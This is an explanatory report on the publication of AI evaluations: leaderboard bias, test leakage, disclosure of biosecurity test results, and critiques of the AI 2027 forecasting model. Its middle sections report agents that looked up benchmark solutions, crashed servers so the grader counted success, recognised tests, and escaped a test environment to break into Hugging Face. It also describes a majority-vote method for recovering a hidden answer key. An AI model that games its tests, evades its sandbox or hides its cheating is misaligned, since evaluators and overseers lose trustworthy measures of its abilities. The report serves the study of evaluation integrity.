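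Versions of a model usually differ, so the best-scoring one doesn't win only by luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena argued that it is good to help developers find their best model. That is true as long as Arena's voters prefer the same things as the people who will use the model.

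LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in, but it shrinks slowly. If the early votes stay in the average, halving a bias that built up over 3,000 votes takes another 3,000, and by then the launch publicity is over. For models whose developers had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until each model had 2,000 fresh votes.

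Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of versions that developers never released, and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. LMArena kept its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena was defending its own site and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on it. The request for more disclosure still seems reasonable, because readers can discount a score if they know it is the best of 27, and disclosing that number reveals nothing about the test.

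### How a hidden test leaks

A developer can score higher by combining many answer sheets than by picking the best one, even on a test it has never seen. Suppose the test has 100 secret yes/no questions, and the developer can submit answer sheets and see their total scores. It fills in a sheet by flipping coins. If the sheet scores below 50, the developer reverses every answer, which turns a score of 46 into 54. The average sheet then scores about 54. The developer does this with many sheets and answers each question by majority vote among them. Because the sheets are right slightly more often than wrong, the random errors mostly cancel out with enough sheets.

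| Sheets submitted | Average score of the best single sheet | Average score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 60% | 66% |
| 100 | 63% | 79% |
| 400 | 65% | 94% |

The developer still knows nothing about the subject. For *k* submissions on a test with *n* questions, the average gain from picking the best sheet can't exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}$$

while the gain from combining the sheets starts out at about

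$$0.32\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

The logarithm of *k* grows very slowly, so the best single sheet soon improves very little. But the majority vote keeps improving until it has recovered nearly the whole answer key. Both gains are smaller on a test with more questions.

A hidden test can leak without a deliberate attack. A team that changes its model, checks the score, and keeps whatever helped is also using its scores to learn about the hidden answers, though less aggressively than an attacker would. Two methods from 2015, the reusable holdout and the Ladder, reduce the leak by giving submitters less information. The Ladder reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the submitter's previous best, so a developer would learn almost nothing from most random answer sheets.

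Years of reuse have sometimes done less harm than this arithmetic suggests. For years, researchers compared image-recognition programs using ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, and ran existing programs on them. Scores fell, but the rankings mostly held. If researchers had been fitting their programs to quirks of the old tests, the programs that had gained most from this should have fallen furthest and dropped in the rankings. Slightly harder photographs would lower scores while leaving the rankings mostly unchanged.

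This is reassuring about repeated scoring, but testing language models raises other problems. The image programs learned from a separate set of labelled photographs, whereas a language model's training data may include the test questions and answers from the web. This contamination also varies between developers. On GSM1k, some families of models lost several points and others lost none, which is enough to change the order of models with similar scores. Some language models can also go online during a test, which the image programs couldn't do.

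### Models that find the answers during the test

An agent with internet access can read anything online on the day of the test, including material that appeared after the model finished training. Writing new questions therefore doesn't prevent this once they are online. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) says that an agent can obtain a benchmark on the evening of the day it was created.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for this behaviour in its own past evaluations. It used an AI tool to search the transcripts, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating. One test, Cybench, consists of problems from past hacking competitions in which the agent has to find a secret string of characters. Competitors often post their solutions after a contest. GPT-5 used posted solutions to solve problems three times, and o3 did so once. In two runs on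 SWE-bench Verified, o3 found a newer version of the software and read how its programmers had fixed the bug.

Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up CAISI's results, reported successful lookups in 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Both figures are lower bounds, because the tool could have missed some. A different kind of cheating was much more common on CVE-Bench, where an agent has to break into a server through a particular security flaw. In 4.8% of runs, agents instead overwhelmed the server until it crashed, and the automatic marking counted that as a success.

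CAISI used a non-public version of CVE-Bench that included some private tasks. Keeping those tasks secret prevented agents from looking up the answers, but it couldn't fix a fault in the marking. Publication might help reduce cheating that exploits such faults, because outsiders can report loopholes. The test's developers have closed several in an updated version.

Looking up answers can affect scores more than CAISI's rates suggest. Scale AI found models searching for benchmark answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many public tests. According to CAISI's *Background*, blocking the site reduced the models' performance by about 15%, though CAISI doesn't specify which questions that figure covers.

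Newer models often try to cheat. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that all five models it studied sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. Searching the internet for solutions was a common method. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This rate counts attempts, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's count of successes. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it believes that no successful cheating has affected its published results. It also reported that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

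A model can also recognise a test while taking it. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice identified the public benchmark BrowseComp and obtained the answers, according to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro often mistook ordinary use for a test.

CAISI and AISI read transcripts and found that models had cheated, which nobody could have seen from the scores. Asking the models is no substitute for this, because when AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Publishing the transcripts would let outsiders look for cheating too, but the transcript of a successful run usually contains the solution, and future models may train on it.

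## Can publishing an evaluation help people cause harm or speed up AI development?

Besides distorting scores, publishing an evaluation might help people misuse AI. It might also help developers who intend no harm build stronger models sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. These concerns apply to different material. A question about pathogens can be dangerous even if it doesn't help developers, and harmless programming tasks can help train a more capable model.

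### What a malicious reader would gain

An evaluator worried about misuse has to ask what an attacker would gain from the publication that libraries, the web and existing AI models don't already offer.

Publishing test content is the clearest way an evaluation could help people cause harm. If an evaluator published questions about weapons or computer intrusion with expert-checked answers, the set would save an attacker time even if every fact were already in print, because the experts had picked out the steps where people get stuck and removed the wrong answers. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models on biology, avoids some of this risk by leaving overtly hazardous material out of its Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions are mostly about laboratory troubleshooting. When SecureBio assessed a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it also replaced the sensitive parts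 of the answers it quoted with vague descriptions in brackets.

An answer key may become less useful to attackers as models improve, because they could ask a model instead. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the virology test, higher than every human specialist who had taken it, and refused none of the questions. But the key would still be more reliable than a model that scores 52%, and nobody can add safeguards to a key once it is online.

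Elicitation methods raise a different problem, because a method that works for an evaluator would also work for an attacker. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) advises evaluators to measure what a model could do after plausible improvements, since someone might fine-tune a stolen model or find better prompts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not the specialists a hostile state could employ. If so, amateurs would gain most from a published method. They would gain little from general advice such as "give the model tools", but much more from a working set-up that an evaluator had spent weeks tuning.

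Published results can help an attacker choose a model. On SecureBio's test about especially dangerous pathogens, one model refused 0.1% of the questions and another refused over 90%. An attacker could find such differences by trying several models, so publishing the figures mainly saves them time and makes them less likely to be noticed. The figures can also mislead. The 0.1% was for the pre-release GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off, so it is weak evidence of how often the released product refuses.

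Finally, an evaluation can draw attention to a threat, which people in the field call an attention hazard. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter described an experiment in which novices with AI models were more than four times as accurate on biosecurity-related tasks as novices with only the internet. A malicious reader learns from this that AI is worth trying, and the evaluator can't hide that without withholding the finding. But officials and AI companies also need the finding, and people have already discussed AI and bioweapons so widely that one more study probably gives few attackers the idea.

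*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post, suggests that the reader who causes harm might also be a future AI model. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which training models on enough text about reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring) made them more likely to do it. The experiment used simple artificial environments, and a developer could filter such text out of its training data, so this is a weak reason to keep an evaluation from human readers.

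### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, AI companies try to decide what to disclose about biology tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, drew up the tiers from discussions among its member companies and outside experts. The middle tier is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. The third tier is for those directly responsible for dealing with a risk, such as the model's developer. In some cases, the right tier may depend on the evaluation's results.

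| Audience | Item | The Forum's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | State it without revealing a hazardous threat model |
| Public | Scientific domain | Name the field, and the sub-field if that is safe |
| Public | High-level methods | Give the type of study and, for a benchmark, one example question with any hazardous parts removed |
| Public | Methods for public benchmarks | Report in full |
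| Public | Participants | Describe their biology expertise and experience with the AI model |
| Public | Models tested* | Name them, but don't draw undue attention to especially vulnerable ones |
| Public | Example tasks* | Give harmless ones |
| Public | Analysis method* | Explain enough for readers to criticise it |
| Public | Main findings* | Give accuracy, overall risk level and human performance |
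| Public | Results on public benchmarks | Report in full |
| Public | Limitations | Mention small samples, biases and doubts about generalising |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models* | Share less if the threat is very severe |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Include sensitive datasets and details of human trials |
| Trusted networks | Detailed interpretation* | Explain what the results imply about risk |
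| Trusted networks | Elicitation methods* | Publish only general principles or the effort spent |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities* | Share more widely after a fix or a set time, such as 12 months |
| Private | Training data | Withhold data used to make a model better at biology tests |
| Private | Private test datasets | Give them only to those who need them for a decision |

The Forum's advice on whether to publish a model's name isn't entirely consistent. It recommends naming a model that is already public, even if this increases the hazard, because outside security experts can then help. But it also recommends withholding the name of a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Both recommendations apply when an evaluator finds such a weakness in a public model.

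The Frontier Model Forum also reports that many of the experts it consulted wanted to make elicitation methods public, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the first tier. As a compromise, it suggests that evaluators could publish the hours they spent on elicitation, or broad principles such as the use of tools. A reader who knows the hours can discount a low score that came from an afternoon's work, but can't tell whether 200 hours were used well.

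### What silence gives away

Some experts told the Forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. But the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level if results show that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

This asymmetry makes sense because a failed test usually contains little that an attacker can use. Wrongly reporting that a model can't do something is also dangerous, since its developer may leave out safeguards it needs. And a low score needs more explanation than a high one, since the model might have failed because the evaluator used it badly.

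Once readers know that developers withhold details about models that cross a threshold, missing details become evidence that a model has crossed it. Suppose that 20 in every 100 models have crossed the threshold. Developers withhold the details for 18 of those 20, and also for 8 of the other 80, perhaps for commercial reasons. Then 18 of the 26 models with missing details have crossed it, so a reader who notices that a model's details are missing can raise their estimate of the probability that it has crossed the threshold from 20% to 69%.

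Publishing the overall risk level avoids most of this guessing and lets the developer keep the hazardous details private. But after a model crosses a threshold, its safety depends on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, so outsiders have even more reason to want evidence. If the developer becomes less open about everything at that point, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the public or avoiding criticism. The developer could withhold the attack methods and still publish how many people tried to break the safeguards, for how long, and how often they succeeded.

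### Published and withheld biology tests

The published biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam are academic. SecureBio's test on dangerous pathogens covers practical laboratory work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse, and SecureBio describes the subjects but doesn't publish the questions. Withholding them seems right, but it means outsiders can't check the answer key the way FutureHouse checked the one for Humanity's Last Exam.

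*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on how AI companies test their models, suggests that companies can get much of the benefit of openness by sharing only part of an evaluation.

Outsiders also need to know whether two evaluators tested the same thing. In 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Concordia AI set out a plan for this in NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*. The group brings together evaluators from China, the European Union, the UK and the US, with technical input from SecureBio. It plans to produce a shared reporting template covering the system tested, the procedure, the results, the uncertainty and the decision the results are meant to inform. Small omissions can matter, because a model may score differently at "high" reasoning effort than at "max", and evaluators don't always report which they used.

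NTI also separates capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations, which test whether a model's protections work, and from uplift studies, which compare people with and without AI help. None of them measures biological risk directly, because an attacker may still lack the materials or the practical skill. A low score can help rule out a capability only if the test could have detected it and the evaluator brought out the model's best performance. The Forum's restriction on sharing elicitation methods therefore makes it harder for readers to judge a claim that a model lacks a capability.

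The working group's members may discuss only public information and may not share exact prompts or ways around safeguards. They can therefore make reports easier to compare, but they can't check one another's secret tests.

### How strong is the evidence of misuse?

The Forum gives no example of someone using a published evaluation to cause harm, and no such case seems to be publicly known. The best-known harm connected with an evaluation in 2026 came from running the evaluation, not publishing it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain test solutions.

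The lack of known cases is some evidence that ordinary capability reports aren't very dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about detailed weapons questions or tuned attack methods, because evaluators have mostly kept those private. Attackers are also unlikely to reveal what they read. Even a clean record can't rule out a rare disaster. If evaluators had published 100 sensitive evaluations and none had led to harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm would still be about 3% per evaluation, which is too high a risk of contributing to a pandemic when the benefit is a slightly more convincing report.

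### Does measuring AI speed up its development?

One evaluation is documented to have influenced AI development, although the effect was probably small. OpenAI's model report for GPT-4 described tests by ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. According to ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work*, Toran Bruce Richards said that reading this description inspired him to write Auto-GPT, a program that had a language model pursue a goal through a long series of steps. ARC Evals thought that someone would soon have written a similar program anyway, since another project, LangChain, had begun independently before ARC Evals' work was published.

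When ARC Evals published its own report in 2023, it removed complete transcripts and detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall, but it was cautious because some reviewers of the draft had serious concerns. These cuts wouldn't have prevented the Auto-GPT case, because a short description was enough to give Richards the idea.

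Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues for publishing more. Christiano had encouraged the ARC Evals project and wrote the piece at the team's request, but he was speaking for himself.

Christiano begins with the benefits of accurate information. Developers take too few precautions if they underestimate their models, and governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent.

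He accepts that the same information can attract investment and help researchers, but he expects this to matter less. The people pushing hardest for faster progress already know what the models can do and are short of computing power and trained staff, so they learn little from a public report, while outsiders learn much more. He also thought that progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models rather than from detailed knowledge of their weaknesses. Useful tricks also tend to be discovered more than once. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently found that it did better when it reasoned in writing.

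The next premise is that faster progress now means slower progress later, because developers use up the easy improvements early. For improvements to language-model agents, Christiano guessed that speeding up by one day now would give back half a day later. He also guessed that a later day would be worth about twice as much for safety research, because researchers could study the dangerous systems themselves. If *r* is the fraction of a day given back and *v* is the value of a later day compared with one now, the net effect, in days at today's value, is

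$$rv - 1$$

With *r* at 0.5 and *v* at 2, this comes to zero. Christiano thought that *r* could reasonably be anything from 0 to 0.9. If *v* stays at 2, the result ranges from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days, so whether there is a gain or a loss depends entirely on the guesses for *r* and *v*.

His last premise is that agents are a relatively safe way to build powerful AI, because they work through steps that people can read and because a better agent can reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model. His overall estimate, which he called a wild guess, was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the downsides, even without counting any special advantage of agents.

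Several people disagreed with parts of this argument. One commenter, habryka, expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments, which would make the agents hard to inspect, but still thought sharing information was good on balance. Developers have since moved a long way toward this kind of training, so the premise about agents looks weaker now, although the argument doesn't require it.

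Other commenters on Christiano's essay questioned his hope of recovering the lost time later. They argued that early work on agents teaches developers how to build better ones, which could speed up later progress instead of slowing it, and that if the next big advance is itself catastrophic, there is no later period in which to recover the time. Another commenter worried that developers would compete for the best result on ARC's tests, and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all models. ARC had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also made it harder to compare models. Publishing only the best performance would also make it harder for an attacker to find the weakest model, but it would prevent customers and regulators from comparing companies.

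*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI company Conjecture, disputes the idea that somebody else would soon have made the same advance. It responds to a similar argument by Christiano about a method of training models with human feedback. It points out that few researchers work at the leading edge of machine learning, so an obvious improvement can go unused for some time. That is a fair warning against assuming that a publication has no effect, but Christiano's example of several people finding the same trick within two months supports his view.

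The benefits are uncertain too. *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV*, a forum discussion, includes the objection that people in power mostly ignore benchmark results, while AI companies use them to measure progress, compete and attract investors. If that is right, Christiano's first premise is false and much of his case fails. His argument for sharing information is still reasonable, but his "5 to 10 times" figure is too speculative to settle a close decision.

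### When a test becomes training material

Christiano wrote before developers often used published tasks to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model works in an environment, which includes the files, tools and simulated applications it can use. An agent benchmark already has the kinds of tasks, grader and environment used in this training. A speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer called environments "essentially the same thing as evals".

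For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training environments. An employee of one company that builds them estimated that it got 10 to 20 times as many requests for environments as for benchmarks. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has offered to pay people who build environments, including ones based on prominent benchmarks.

Researchers have also trained models directly on published tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) used 12 of the 75 tasks in MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle data-science competitions. They trained a small model separately on each task, using the benchmark's own grader to calculate the reward. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, by 22% on average. But they tested the small model on the same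 tasks it had trained on, so the gain doesn't show that it improved at machine learning engineering in general.

*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) includes 68 MLE-bench competitions in a larger collection, with 150 tasks for training and 50 for evaluation. Well-known benchmark tasks were favoured for the evaluation set, but it is too small to hold all 68 competitions, so some almost certainly went into training. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) also splits two older benchmarks into training and test tasks. For one, ALFWorld, it uses four types of household task for training and two for testing.

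Whether publishing an evaluation speeds up AI development depends partly on whether training on its tasks improves models at other tasks. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that it can. It contains more than 360 game tasks for training and evaluation. Training on 100 of them improved a small model's performance on a separate set of reasoning problems, where it scored 63.5% and beat versions trained on mathematics or code. Scale AI's *RL Environments* claims that models trained in the company's environments improved on the corresponding public benchmarks, but Scale sells those environments, and the gains could just reflect practice on similar tasks.

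Most benchmarks are probably too small to help a leading developer much. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* argues that a few dozen or a few hundred tasks are enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. Some researchers are therefore generating tasks automatically, as in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026).

Barber and Denain report that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000. At $20,000 each, all 228 tasks in METR's early-2026 collection would cost about $4.6 million. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, so getting the whole collection free would save it less than 0.5% of that. A university group or a small company would gain proportionately more from free tasks.

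Secrecy also can't stop the people who build tests from using their skills elsewhere. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes a company whose three founders all came from Epoch AI. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training agents and aims to automate all work. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, covered the angry reaction to the company's launch.

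The case for withholding an evaluation is stronger when it tests dangerous skills. A published set of hacking tasks with a working grader could help someone train an openly available model to hack, even if no single task contained anything secret. That person would need fewer tasks than a leading developer, because they would be trying to improve only one skill.

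## What happened when models forecasting AI progress were published?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group also published the forecasting model behind the story's dates, with its inputs and code. Outsiders have since found mistakes in the model, disputed its assumptions and run it with their own numbers, and the group has replaced it.

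### How the AI 2027 model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecast when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". It defined this as an AI system that the company could run as 30 agents for every research engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. In the AI 2027 scenario, which the forecast accompanies, a company develops such a system in March 2027.

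The simpler of their two methods takes METR's 80% time horizon and works out how long it would take to reach the task length a superhuman coder needs. These were the main inputs:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1.5 months | Judgement |
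| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | A compromise between trends over different periods |
| Chance that doublings keep getting faster | 45% | 40% | Judgement, with a little data |
| Time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months | Past price falls, adjusted by judgement |

Most of these numbers are the middle of a range. Lifland's range for the horizon a superhuman coder needs ran from one month to 1,200 years. A program repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and recorded when the superhuman coder arrived each time.

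The chance that doublings keep getting faster matters a great deal. At 2,000 hours to a working year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16.3 doublings. If each takes 4.5 months, that is 73 months. This is ordinary exponential growth. In what Lifland and Jurkovic called the superexponential case, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, so *n* doublings take, in months,

$$4.5\left(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}\right) = 45\left(1 - 0.9^n\right)$$

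For 16.3 doublings this comes to 37 months, about half as long. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months without passing it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The horizon required for a superhuman coder has little effect on the date, since raising it from ten years to a million years adds less than seven months.

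Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2025 to 2039 and Jurkovic's from 2025 to 2033. Their overall forecasts, which allowed for factors the model left out, had later medians of 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

Their second method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, METR's research engineering problems. It then adds the time needed to close various gaps between that benchmark and real work. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used the same method with their own estimates and got a median of 2032, against 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. The published estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, show where they disagreed:

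| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests and feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Juggling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

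FutureSearch was more optimistic about longer tasks, the part of the forecast with the most data. Its date was later, 2032, mainly because it expected AI to struggle without feedback and allowed more time for unknown obstacles. Readers could not have worked this out from the date alone.

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, FutureSearch endorsed the method partly because forecasters can estimate each piece separately, but warned that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

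### The argument over the growth curve

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. Much of it concerned the superexponential curve, which Lifland and Jurkovic had described in a sentence without giving the equation. Once titotal wrote out the equation, it was obvious that the curve reached infinity at a finite date.

The formula's horizon becomes infinite on the same date however good AI is at the start. If the horizon in March 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, AI would need about 36 more doublings to reach Lifland's ten years, but the formula would add only eight months to the forecast. The blogger thezvi, who largely defended the forecast, agreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that this exposed a fault, but said it mattered little for a model that always started at 15 minutes.

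About six months later, AI Futures Project published a long reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond problem, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 90% as long as the last.

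They had two main arguments for some kind of speed-up. The first was that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, which steady exponential growth can never reach. The second was that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, whereas very short tasks depend more on separate bits of specialist knowledge. An AI that can manage a thousand-year project therefore probably has most of what it needs for a two-thousand-year one.

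titotal objected that, near its end, the curve takes AI from thousand-year tasks to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks. A developer couldn't gather much new data or hardware in that time, so it is hard to see what would cause the jump.

The arguments for an eventual speed-up make it plausible but leave its timing and strength almost completely open. Lifland tried to estimate these by judging how hard various doublings would be, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks, he estimated that each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the one before, and comparing weeks with years, he got 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the ratio stays constant, the predicted time horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with a ratio of 0.93 and after 15 months with 0.7. METR's correction of March 2026, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%, would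 move such a forecast by only about six weeks.

The historical data didn't determine the shape of the growth curve either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months then. AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the past data and said it relied more on its conceptual arguments. It now thinks the superexponential case deserved more than the 45% probability Lifland gave it.

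It did give up one argument. The original write-up had claimed that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this supported faster growth. titotal pointed out that this would instead mean slower progress, because if older models sat unreleased for longer, the real gaps between models were longer than their release dates suggest.

### Mismatches between the write-up and the code

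titotal also compared the write-up with the code. For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would reach their target score in 2026. But the simulation didn't use this result. It drew dates from ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

AI Futures Project replied that the write-up included these ranges, along with a reason for adjusting the fitted curve. The ranges were there, and titotal had to withdraw a claim that they had been left out. But AI Futures Project accepted that it had been unclear, and that there was little point to the RE-Bench step, which it had kept partly because it was short of time.

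Another problem was that the graph of rising time horizons on the *AI 2027* website looked like output from the model but wasn't. The authors had drawn a simplified curve in which each doubling was meant to get 15% easier, where the model used 10%. Two of them later posted versions of the graph with new AI results added and suggested that the results supported their forecast. After titotal complained, they found that they had drawn the 15% curve incorrectly too.

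AI Futures Project apologised, but argued that the mistake had weakened its own case. The model's typical path was lower in 2025 than the curve on the graph, so the new results would have looked even better against the real model. That may be true, but readers who thought the graph tested the model's forecast were seeing the results compared with a different curve.

The most consequential error was in how the model let AI speed up AI research. The authors estimated that AI was already making progress about 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The code had to fill in the values between. At the halfway point it took the geometric mean of the two:

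$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06$$

Lifland had meant to do this only with the extra speed, the part above 1, and then add the 1 back:

$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

titotal noticed that something was wrong by running the model backwards. For past years it gave multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI tools had made research slower than having no AI at all. The authors then traced this to the missing subtraction. Fixing it moved the median date by about nine months. A reader with only the write-up couldn't have found the error, because the write-up didn't specify the calculation precisely enough.

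The authors had advertised a bounty for useful criticism, and they paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The fixes these two prompted, along with a few smaller ones the authors added, moved Lifland's median for the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

In their first reply, in June 2025, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had said that the critique didn't overturn their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They still held this after the fixes, and a 30% chance is serious. But the fixes pushed the model's median forecast back by 27 months, nearly doubling the 28-month wait it had predicted in April 2025.

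### What the authors changed

In December 2025 the group released a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), with a website where anyone can change the inputs. The model has no RE-Bench step, and its simulations begin in 2012, which makes them easier to compare with what has already happened.

With Lifland's inputs, the new model's median for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the one from the old time-horizon method. The authors broke the difference down roughly as follows:

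| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Companies' computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Part of the first change came from fixing the bug titotal had helped to find. Another part came from dropping an assumption the authors hadn't realised they were making, that software research doesn't get harder as it advances. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, but economists who study innovation usually expect diminishing returns.

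The authors said that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had, which suggests that the original date depended on modelling choices as well as data. Directly fixing the mistakes titotal found moved the forecast by about nine months, much less than rebuilding the model did. But the critique also influenced the rebuilding, since the authors credit titotal with convincing them to pay more attention to how well the model's simulations fit the past.

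The dates have moved earlier again since then. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the new model came out. (An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.) Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. One reason was that the group had switched to METR's revised task collection. In its next update, AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

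All this was hard for outsiders to follow. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct misunderstandings in the news coverage. The website had been showing results with Lifland's inputs by default, and the group switched to Kokotajlo's to reduce the confusion. Some confusion was probably unavoidable, because in April 2025 Lifland alone had published three medians for the same event. His two methods gave 2027 and 2028, and his overall judgement was 2030.

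### Earlier models

Other researchers have also reused and updated older forecasts. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a report that used "biological anchors", meaning comparisons with living things, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train AI that could transform the world. Cotra's median estimate for when that much computing power would be available was 2050.

According to AI Futures Project, two later models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, adopted this way of estimating the requirement. Both also calculated how AI would speed up its own development by automating research, which Cotra's approach had not done. Davidson's inputs gave an arrival date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, and GATE's median inputs gave 2034.

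Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. With newer data, the Full Takeoff Model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. So correcting a published forecast can move its date earlier as well as later, and critics can do this without building a new model. AI Futures Project adopted the idea of modelling automated research but dropped the comparison with the brain, because it thought METR's time horizons were better evidence.

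### Grading a forecast before its date arrives

Nobody can yet say whether a superhuman coder will arrive in 2027 or 2032, but if a model forecasts the path as well as the final date, people can check its predictions along the way.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5 about 5.5 months later, on 7 August, with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. That increase is about 0.79 of a doubling, which gives a doubling time of about 7 months. This is roughly 65% of the pace implied by the forecasting model's 4.5-month doubling time.

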